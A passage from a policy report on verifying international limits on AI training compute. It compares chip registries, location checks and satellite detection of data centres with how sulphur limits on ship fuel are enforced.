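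The margin would also shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To preserve the margin, a treaty would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after the next. A limit that low would apply to ordinary computers, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

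Scher and colleagues considered and rejected gentler versions of the rule. Monitoring only new chips would leave existing chips unmonitored, and the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Voluntary registration would not satisfy governments that distrust each other, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments would therefore have to find existing chips as well as track new ones.

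Scher and colleagues' draft is the only one of the eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that requires owners to bring their chips together in monitored facilities. Seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are, and six include tracking of chip production.

### Tracking chips from the factory

New chips should be easier to control than fuel because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* relies on three bottlenecks. TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors, also dominates the packaging that joins them to fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

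Under this scheme, a verifier would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. By default, governments would refuse any transfer outside the system, and they would halt production at any factory the verifier could not track. If tracking failed altogether, they could stop the production of AI chips worldwide, because only a handful of plants would have to close. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the scheme is technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles.

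Governments have no such control over the supply of ship fuel. Many companies blend and sell it, and a batch can't be identified once it has been mixed with another. ICS and other industry bodies proposed a worldwide licensing scheme for suppliers, but IMO's members gave it only preliminary consideration in 2019. Singapore already had a national scheme. The carriage ban controls what is in a ship's tanks but does not make high-sulphur fuel scarce, because suppliers can still sell it openly for ships with scrubbers. Marine Link's *HSFO Sales Rebound After Pre-IMO 2020 Correction* (2021) reports that Singapore sold 3.1 million tonnes of it in the first quarter of 2021, 47% more than a year earlier but less than a third of the amount in early 2019.

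Chips also last much longer than fuel. A ship burns its fuel within weeks, so regulators have to keep checking new deliveries, and a crew can burn illegal fuel before an inspector arrives. A chip works for years, remains after an illegal training run, and carries a serial number that a registry can link to an owner and a place.

The supply chain becomes less orderly after the chips leave the factory, because designers often sell them through intermediaries. A chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches its user. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite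 American export controls. Nobody knows the true number, because researchers have to infer it from the smuggling that investigators detect.

Having only a few chip manufacturers therefore does not guarantee control over where the chips end up. A treaty would have one advantage over export controls, because China would help enforce it instead of trying to obtain the chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten accept that diverting chips in transit becomes easier when a violator needs fewer of them. If the limit were 16 H100-equivalents, a violator could exceed it by diverting three servers.

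Sending staff with every shipment of chips would be expensive. Manufacturers used to send people to watch a production run and accompany the sealed crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. American authorities have tried a cheaper method on a small scale, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers may reveal a diverted shipment, but they cannot replace a record of where every chip is.

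### Location checks and the law in 2026

No government appears to keep a full registry of AI chips yet. The closest thing in development is location verification, which American politicians and researchers want to use against smuggling. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining location checks with a central registry and concludes that a software version of the checks could be ready soon at fairly low cost.

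The method that IAPS favours measures delay. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is no more than 150 km away. Slow networks make the chip seem more distant than it is, but they cannot make it seem closer. With several servers, a verifier can narrow down the area where the chip must be.

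Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared delay measurements with physical inspections, inspections by video or mail, companies' stock-management software, satellite positioning, and location estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They judged whether each method is accurate, secure, repeatable and open to checking, and concluded that only physical inspections and delay measurements meet all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up leads.

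The limited accuracy of location verification is a greater problem for a treaty than for export controls. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, which is what an export control officer needs to know. But it is too imprecise to distinguish a chip in a monitored data centre from one in a warehouse across the road, so a treaty would still need inspectors to count the chips in each facility.

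Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious weakness in an export control, but it would matter less under a monitored-site rule, because the verifier would examine the work of any chip at a monitored site and could treat any large group of chips elsewhere as a violation.

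Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make some location checks compulsory. The bill was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that it had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. By July its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

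The bill would not necessarily require delay measurements, because the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site, or periodic certificates from an American company that it still has secure control of its chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman objects that the audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also criticises the draft for giving the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

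For a treaty, the bill's scope is a bigger limitation than its deadline. It covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not those that stay in the United States. China would learn nothing from it about American data centres, so the bill could serve as a trial of the technology but not as the American half of a mutual registry.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. MIT Technology Review published his account, which also appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite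 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Voltgrid News reported on 30 November that Nvidia plans location verification for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, but the company has given no start date. Its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

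Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, and a system would check the licence before a chip could connect. This would be much closer to a possession rule than the Chip Security Act, because it would require permission to use a chip rather than only recording where the chip went.

### A permission with conditions

A ship without a scrubber cannot lawfully burn high-sulphur fuel, except in the rare case where a port state accepts that nothing else was available, so an inspector who finds it in the fuel tanks can normally infer a violation. Every AI chip, however, has lawful uses, such as running existing models, and Scher and colleagues want most of those uses to continue. A possession rule for chips therefore bans them outside monitored sites, like the carriage ban on fuel, and allows them inside, like the exception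 for ships with scrubbers.

| What the inspector finds | Is possession lawful? | What proves a violation |
|---|---|---|
| High-sulphur fuel on a ship without a scrubber | No | A sample from the fuel tank |
| High-sulphur fuel on a ship with a scrubber | Yes, if the exhaust is clean enough | Evidence of what left the funnel |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site | No | A count of the chips |
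| AI chips inside a monitored site | Yes, if the work is permitted | Evidence of what the chips computed |

The exception for ships with scrubbers is fairly small. Bradley estimated in 2020 that only 3% of ships had them, though these accounted for 15% of the fleet's tonnage. The equivalent exception for monitored chips would cover nearly every large cluster in the world. A ban on possessing unmonitored chips would make hidden clusters easier to prosecute once someone found them, but checking most of the world's AI computing would depend on how well the verifier monitored declared sites.

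The Belgian record shows the risk of relying on that kind of permission. Ships with scrubbers may legally carry the dirtiest fuel, so the worst failures occur on ships that comply with the carriage ban. The operator of a monitored data centre would likewise legally possess enough chips for a prohibited run. If the monitoring failed, the operator could start the run without acquiring more chips.

A treaty could improve on the scrubber exception by changing who controls the instruments. The shipowner runs the sensors on a ship with a scrubber, and an inspector later reads the log. Scher and colleagues would instead begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They hope to develop tamper-resistant chip features that would allow more uses with fewer inspections. Those features would save much labour, but they would be in the operator's building for years at a time, just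 as a scrubber's sensors are on the shipowner's vessel. Belgium found most of its confirmed scrubber violations by following up measurements made independently of the shipowner, and a treaty that reduced inspections would need a similar outside check on its chips.

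## Measuring ship exhaust at sea

A ship's crew has days to prepare before a port inspector boards, so since 2015 authorities around the North Sea and Baltic have also measured exhaust from ships under way, using sensors on shore, on bridges and on aircraft. The authorities can do this without the owner's permission or records.

### From a plume to a sulphur percentage

When fuel burns, nearly all its sulphur becomes sulphur dioxide and nearly all its carbon becomes carbon dioxide. The wind dilutes both gases equally, so the ratio between them stays almost the same as the plume spreads and reflects the ratio of sulphur to carbon in the fuel.

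The instrument, usually called a sniffer, measures both gases in the air before, during and after a plume passes, and the analyst subtracts the background levels. Beecken, Weigelt and colleagues (2023), in *Performance assessment of state-of-the-art and novel methods for remote compliance monitoring*, give the formula

S = 0.232 × SO₂ / CO₂

where S is the fuel's sulphur content in per cent, SO₂ is the rise in sulphur dioxide in parts per billion, and CO₂ is the rise in carbon dioxide in parts per million. The analyst adds up each rise over the whole plume, because many sulphur dioxide sensors take about 40 seconds to respond and carbon dioxide sensors only one. This is the formula for ships with scrubbers in different units. The 0.232 comes from the weights of the atoms. A sulphur atom weighs 2.67 times as much as a carbon atom, and ship fuel is about 87% carbon. Multiplying the two gives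 2.32, and the choice of units accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

A drone pilot looks for a spot 50 to 100 metres from the funnel where carbon dioxide is 100 to 200 parts per million above background. Suppose the drone records a steady rise of 150 parts per million in carbon dioxide and 60 parts per billion in sulphur dioxide. The fuel's sulphur content is then 0.232 × 60 / 150, or 0.093%, within the 0.10% limit for emission control areas. If sulphur dioxide had risen by 130 parts per billion instead, the sulphur content would have been 0.20%.

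Several hundred metres away, the first plume might raise carbon dioxide by only 3 parts per million and sulphur dioxide by 1.2 parts per billion. The formula still gives 0.093%, but most standard instruments cannot reliably detect so little sulphur dioxide.

The operator must also work out which ship produced the plume. Large ships continuously broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and the operator combines these signals with the wind direction. If the plumes of two ships may have mixed, the operator discards the reading. A fixed station can do all this automatically. For example, a sniffer on Denmark's Great Belt Bridge spot-checked passing ships in 2018 for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2019).

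Some errors make a ship look cleaner than it is. A little of the sulphur leaves the funnel as sulphate particles, which the sensors miss, and very humid air seems to lower the readings. The most common type of sulphur dioxide instrument can also read too high, because it responds slightly to nitric oxide, which every ship's engine emits, so analysts have to correct for this.

### Why alerts start above the limit

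In autumn 2020 Beecken and colleagues ran eight sniffers side by side for six weeks on the River Elbe near Hamburg. They analysed 966 plumes from 436 ships and compared the results with fuel samples from 34 ships and delivery notes from five. Seven of the eight sniffers tended to read too low. At 95% confidence, the total uncertainty ranged from 0.05 percentage points for a new laser instrument to 0.09 for the least accurate sniffers. The team concluded that the sniffers could detect a violation with 95% confidence only if the fuel contained more than about 0.15% to 0.19% sulphur, whereas a fuel laboratory can do so at just over 0.11%.

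Many ships burn fuel just under the 0.10% sulphur limit, so even a small measurement error can push a lawful ship's reading over it. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Airborne Monitoring of Sulphur Emissions from Ships in Danish Waters* (2023) lists 602 helicopter measurements from 2022. The agency's cut-off of 0.15% flagged 22 of them, whereas a cut-off at the limit itself would have flagged 179, or 30%.

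Belgium has used three alert levels since 2020, according to how confident the aircrew can be that the ship is over the limit.

| Reading (% sulphur) | Confidence level |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 68% |
| 0.20 | 95% |
| 0.30 | 99% |

A 68% confidence level would be far too low to justify a fine, but an alert only means that an inspector may board the ship.

Van Roy and colleagues checked the Belgian aircraft's readings against 51 fuel samples and 56 records from scrubbers. They put the overall deviation at 9%, well below the 25% that Belgium allows for when it sets its alert levels. The typical differences were larger when they broke the results down by sulphur level, at 16% to 23%. They also left out many fuel samples because the inspection came too late or the ship had been switching fuels when the aircraft passed. Leaving these out was reasonable for testing the instrument, but it means the check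 doesn't measure how often a real alert will match a later fuel sample.

### Violation rates by place and year

Between 2015 and 2022, authorities and their contractors measured ships' exhaust 115,274 times in the North Sea and Baltic control areas. The share of readings above 0.15%, the threshold used here for a violation, fell from 7.1% to 0.7%. Plume measurement therefore meets two criteria for a proven method, scale and independence from shipowners, at least as well as port sampling does.

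Measured violation rates varied widely by location. Fixed stations, which are mostly near ports, detected violations on 1.0% of passing ships, while aircraft, helicopters and drones, which mostly operate further out, detected them on 5.3%. About 88% of all measurements came from fixed stations, so the fall to 0.7% mainly reflects ships close to port.

Part of the difference comes from how the operators selected ships. A fixed station measures every ship that passes, including compliant ferries that pass repeatedly, so it probably understates the violation rate. Aircrews avoid measuring the same ship twice. They also tend to choose ships that look more likely to violate the limit, and to skip small coastal vessels and ships that never leave the control area, so their rate is probably too high.

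Crews also seem to comply more often near ports. Violations become more common from about 70 to 90 km out, and beyond 180 km the distance from port makes no difference. These distances are rough because they come from only a few measuring locations, but crews have an obvious reason to comply near port, where an inspector may soon come aboard and the sensors are in known positions. Verifiers of a compute limit should likewise not assume that developers comply as often elsewhere as they do at sites with permanent instruments.

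Violations are most common at the edge of the control area, where ships arriving from the ocean should already have switched to 0.10% fuel. Measurements there found about 30% of ships in violation, but they covered only 137 ships, 114 of them in 2016. More recent campaigns off Brest, at the western entrance to the English Channel, found a far lower rate. Belgium's aircraft caught 14 of 189 ships there in 2024, or 7%, according to *North Sea aerial surveillance in 2024* by the Institute of Natural Sciences, which runs the aircraft programme. The institute's *North Sea aerial surveillance in 2025* reports only four of 167 a year later, but attributes the low number mostly to rain and humidity, which removed sulphur dioxide from the plumes before the aircraft could measure it.

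The yearly counts from aircraft inside the control area show how the rate has changed.

| Year | Measured by | Ships with high readings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Danish helicopter | 49 of 614 | 8.0% |
| 2019 | Danish helicopter | 22 of 615 | 3.6% |
| 2020 | Danish helicopter | 12 of 602 | 2.0% |
| 2021 | Danish helicopter | 13 of 600 | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Danish helicopter | 22 of 602 | 3.7% |
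| 2024 | Belgian aircraft | 31 of 743 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | Belgian aircraft | 23 of 731 | 3.1% |

The Danish agency gives 7.3% for 2018, which doesn't match its own count. The Danish figures are based on the 0.15% cut-off, while the Belgian ones include every ship the aircrew considered suspicious, so the two series are not strictly comparable.

More than half of the Danish fall came between 2018 and 2019, before the global limit took effect and before the pandemic, which makes surveillance a more plausible explanation. The helicopter flights had begun in 2017, and the Danish agency says that ships know about them and seemed to be adapting. But its evidence for this is thin, and the company that flies the helicopter wrote the report. In 2022 the rate returned to its 2019 level although the flights had continued, so surveillance alone can't explain the trend. The agency suspects that the price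 of low-sulphur fuel was behind the 2022 change.

### From an alert to proof

An aircraft reading does not count as independent legal evidence of a violation, so someone still has to board the ship and sample its fuel. Belgian aircrews email suspicious readings to their country's inspectors and share them with other countries through the THETIS-EU database. Since 2019 the aircraft's readings, including those from compliant ships, have gone into the database automatically, so inspectors can avoid spending time on ships that were recently found clean.

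Van Roy and colleagues tracked Belgium's sulphur alerts from 2016 to 2022. Inspectors followed up 46% of the alerts, and 43% of those inspections confirmed a violation, meaning fuel above 0.11% sulphur. About 20 of every 100 alerts therefore led to a confirmed violation.

Most of the loss occurs before anyone boards the ship. Only about a third of the suspicious ships were heading to a Belgian port. Inspectors there followed up 68% of the alerts they received, but those in other EU countries followed up only 36%. Some ships stayed in port too briefly or arrived in the evening or at a weekend, when there were not enough inspectors. Others were leaving the EU, so inspectors had to wait for them to come back.

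Delay also makes a violation harder to confirm. The average gap between alert and inspection was 49 days, while the median for confirmed violations was two days. A crew that switches fuels late will normally finish within hours, and after seven weeks the ship may be burning a different batch. Even a short delay seems to matter. Inspections in Belgian ports confirmed 39% of alerts, compared with 48% elsewhere. Van Roy and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the ships in the Belgian cases were bound for Antwerp, five to six hours up the River Scheldt, which gives the crew more time to switch.

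Therefore, not all of the 57% of inspections that confirmed no violation followed false alarms, but nobody knows how many did. The early instruments caused some false alarms because hydrocarbons in the exhaust raised the sulphur dioxide reading until Belgium fitted a filter in 2020.

The fuel samples are a better test of whether alerts are useful. After an alert, 38% of samples contained more than 0.15% sulphur, compared with 6% of samples taken without one. The advantage of alerts over random selection is probably larger, since inspectors do not choose the other ships at random. Of the 32 police reports that Belgian inspectors filed over sulphur from 2016 to 2022, 13 began with a remote measurement.

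Remote measurement is also cheap once the aircraft is available. Belgium's aircraft measures about 1,000 ships a year, eight times as many as inspectors sample in port. Each reading adds about €122 to the cost of the surveillance programme, whereas a port inspection for sulphur costs about €540. Van Roy and colleagues estimate that inspectors choosing ships at random would spend €20,000 for each violation they confirmed, and that using aircraft alerts for a third of inspections would cut this to about €9,600, including the cost of the flights. This estimate assumes that inspectors follow up every alert, but in practice they follow up far fewer. If they followed up 80%, the estimated saving would fall from 52% to 42%.

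A verifier of compute limits who relied on remote signs of a violation would also need inspectors who could respond quickly and governments that acted on each other's alerts. Even with a shared database and the same law, Belgium and its neighbours followed up fewer than half of the alerts.

### The global limit in the open ocean

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the 0.10% limit in European control areas, which cover a small part of the world's oceans. Researchers have much less data on whether ships obey the 0.50% limit elsewhere.

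Distance is the main obstacle to measuring ship exhaust at sea. *Cost-effectiveness of different approaches for compliance monitoring* (Verbeek, van Dinther and colleagues, 2022) compared the available methods for an EU research project.

| Method | Where it works | Cost per ship measured | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed station | Mostly ports | €20–770 | Wind direction |
| Small drone | Up to 5 km from shore | €140–350 | Daylight, airspace rules |
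| Large drone | Up to 50 km from shore | €400–1,000 | Daylight, airspace rules |
| Crewed aircraft | Up to 100 km from shore | €200–870 | Daylight |

Satellites cover the whole globe when the sky is clear, but they measure total pollution over an area and cannot single out one ship. Verbeek and colleagues recommend putting sensors in ships' funnels that would report continuously by satellite, at a cost of €500 to €7,500 per ship a year. That would extend monitoring to the open ocean, but shipowners would control the sensors, as they do on ships with scrubbers.

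The best evidence from the open ocean comes from a large British research aircraft with a range of 1,500 km. *SO2 and NOx emissions from ships in North-East Atlantic waters* (Lee, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) reports its measurements of ships off Portugal in 2019, and in the Bay of Biscay and the approaches to the English Channel in 2021 and 2022. The paper describes the later measurements as the first made by aircraft outside a control area since the global limit changed.

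Average fuel sulphur content fell from 3.03% in 2019 to 0.31% in 2021 and 0.25% in 2022. In 2019, eight of 19 ships had readings above the old limit of 3.50%. One reading was 9.8%, which is implausibly high for ship fuel, so some of the 2019 measurements may be too high. In 2021 and 2022, only five of 78 ships exceeded the new limit of 0.50%, or four after allowing for measurement error and for the possible effect of nitric oxide on the instrument. The two highest readings were about 1.5% and 1.8%.

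Five out of 78 is 6.4%, but with so few ships the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, because pilots preferred large ships with tall funnels. Container ships made up 38% of the sample but only 13% of the world's fleet, and ships under 50,000 tonnes were under-represented. Lee and colleagues found no link between sulphur content and a ship's size or age, and argue that the skewed sample therefore matters little. That is plausible for the average sulphur content, but five violations are too few to show which kinds of ship break the limit. Later in the paper, they also mention 13 ships that exceeded the limit in 2021 alone, without explaining the figure.

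The average fell too far for any of these problems to explain the drop, so most ships in these waters must have switched to cleaner fuel or cleaned their exhaust. The violation rate is much less certain. These were also busy waters close to Europe, where many ships would soon face European inspectors. There appear to be no comparable measurements from the Indian Ocean, the South Atlantic or the middle of the Pacific.

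In 2019, Lee and colleagues also measured a large container ship at 4.29% sulphur off Portugal and 0.06% in the English Channel. The ship had no scrubber on record, so it had probably switched to low-sulphur fuel for the control area while breaking the looser limit outside it.

### Russian-linked ships

Belgium's aircraft has also found a group of ships that port inspections mostly miss. *Air pollution by Russian shadow fleet in the North Sea* (Institute of Natural Sciences, 2026) combines the aircraft's measurements from 2015 to 2025 with ship-tracking data and lists of sanctioned vessels. It counts a ship as Russian-linked if it is under sanctions, trades with Russian ports or sails under the Russian flag.

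Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian-linked ships complied about as often as others. Since then, 14.8% of them have been in violation, compared with 0.7% of the rest of the fleet. In 2025 they made up about 5% of the ships the aircraft measured but nearly 30% of the violations. The 0.7% is well below the roughly 3% of all ships that Belgium now reports as suspicious each year, so the study probably uses a stricter cut-off. Only about 37 of the 731 ships measured in 2025 were Russian-linked, but a twentyfold difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

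On an average day, almost four sanctioned ships and more than four others that trade with Russia pass through Belgian waters. Many never call at an EU port, so no European inspector samples their fuel or reads their delivery notes. A compliance rate based only on port inspections would leave them out. Remote measurement includes them, but Belgium relies on a port visit to prove a suspected violation, and these ships don't make one.

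### Evidence that the violation produces

Plume measurement works because burning illegal fuel produces the evidence. The ratio of sulphur dioxide to carbon dioxide in the plume indicates a probable breach, and the plume can be traced to one ship's funnel. The crew can't run the engine without releasing these gases, and if they remove enough of the sulphur dioxide first, the ship complies. An aircraft can detect a probable breach in a single pass because the limit applies to a concentration.

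Prohibited training emits nothing as specific as the sulphur in a ship's exhaust. A cluster draws electricity and releases heat whether or not its work is permitted. Someone who spotted an unreported data centre from a distance would have grounds for asking to inspect it, as a Belgian aircrew does after a suspicious reading, but the aircrew also knows which rule the ship has probably broken.

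## Finding undeclared computing clusters

The equipment that powers and cools a data centre is usually visible from above and stays in place for years, whereas a ship's plume soon disperses. But seeing this equipment only tells an observer that the building probably contains a lot of computers. It doesn't reveal whether they are training a model or how many operations a training run has used.

### Recognising a data centre from above

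Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, which its analysts study mainly through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also indicates a site's size. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. They expect their estimates of the power available to a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

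An analyst who knows a site's power can estimate how many chips it has and how fast they could compute, but not what they have computed. In six months at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and anywhere from none to all of that might have gone into one prohibited model. Thermal images from drones can help show that a site is operating.

Epoch's analysts often begin with a lead, such as a company announcement or a news story. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The database is therefore good evidence that analysts can find sites whose owners are not hiding them, but weak evidence that they can find hidden ones.

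### The 10-megawatt limit

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compare three cluster sizes to estimate the smallest cluster that outsiders can identify.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
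| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these clusters needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for a building of that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A cluster of 1,000 chips looks much like any medium-sized commercial building, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but these pictures also show only the outside, and the aircraft need permission to fly over.

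The 10 MW limit rests on one open study of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, because a classifier that detected half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

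Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

Some data centres above the limit are also exceptions. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

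The conversion from megawatts to chips is rough but reasonable. The five largest sites Epoch AI lists have between about 790 and 1,240 H100-equivalents for each megawatt available to their computers. But satellites detect the cooling plant, which depends on electrical power. As chips become more efficient, a site just below 10 MW will hold more computing power, even if analysts get no worse at finding it.

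Concealment weakens every method of finding clusters, as does spreading a training run over many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that a verifier could not rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000.

### What an undetected cluster could train

The table gives the time that clusters of these sizes would take to cross the thresholds in the treaty proposals, calculated with the chip-time formula. It assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

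| Cluster (H100s) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

Epoch believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve these times.

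Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a prohibition at 10^27 FLOP, provided nobody concealed a large site. A cluster just below the detection limit would need four to eight years to reach that total. It could break the 10^25 FLOP prohibition proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues within a month, and exceed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in three days. Even 100 chips in a container could exceed that ceiling in less than a year.

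Limits on a cluster's speed are closer to what satellite images can detect. Miotti's proposal would also prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. An analyst who could find every site above 10 MW could find nearly every breach of either limit. But both proposals would also require licences for much slower clusters, starting at about 100 H100s under Miotti's and 1,000 under Aguirre's, and satellite images would not help to find these slower clusters if they were unlicensed.

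### Tracing chips instead of buildings

A verifier can also subtract the chips that known owners hold from the chips that manufacturers have sold. The difference is the most that could be hidden. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use this method on Epoch AI's data, which attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mixed category of others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million untraced.

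A million H100-equivalents in one place could reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, so this upper bound gives little reassurance by itself. It is more useful when combined with satellite images, because a cluster that large would need about a gigawatt of power and would be among the largest data centres in the world. Neither method rules out small clusters.

*How to Catch a GPU* refers to H100-equivalents as chips, but they are a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* weights each chip by its peak speed at 8-bit precision, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore contain only about 4,300 TPUv7 chips.

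No one has traced the chips one by one, either. Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing up manufacturers' sales using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending, according to its *Methodology*. The results can shift considerably. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the total amount that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to trace.

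Most of the "other" owners probably have nothing to hide. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says they include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. A treaty verifier with access to manufacturers' sales records could identify many of them quickly.

### From owners to locations

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities with 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but the two figures appear to come from different dates. The 15% matches Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

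| Date | Share of global AI compute at sites in Epoch's database |
|---|---|
| Launch of the database | about 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% (5.2 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents) |
| 16 September 2026 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%) |

The March figure comes from *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, and the September figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest figure is in Epoch AI's description of its methods.

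The share has tripled since the launch, so the low early figure reflected how much research the analysts had done more than what they were able to find. The remaining 54% is not necessarily hidden either, because Epoch gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 100 MW mark is ten times the supposed detection limit, and Epoch warns that many data centres below that mark are missing and could together hold a lot of computing power.

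The database covers the United States best, because companies there publish permits and announce their plans. American officials would most need such data for China, but Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the figures on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country discloses little. Analysts can still study individual Chinese sites. In November, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This estimate puts Horinger at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, well above the detection limit.

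Customs records can at least show which country chips went to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses these records and China's own chip production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Evidence from smuggled chips

Chip smuggling shows how much computing power can be missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Prosecutors and journalists have publicly alleged the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

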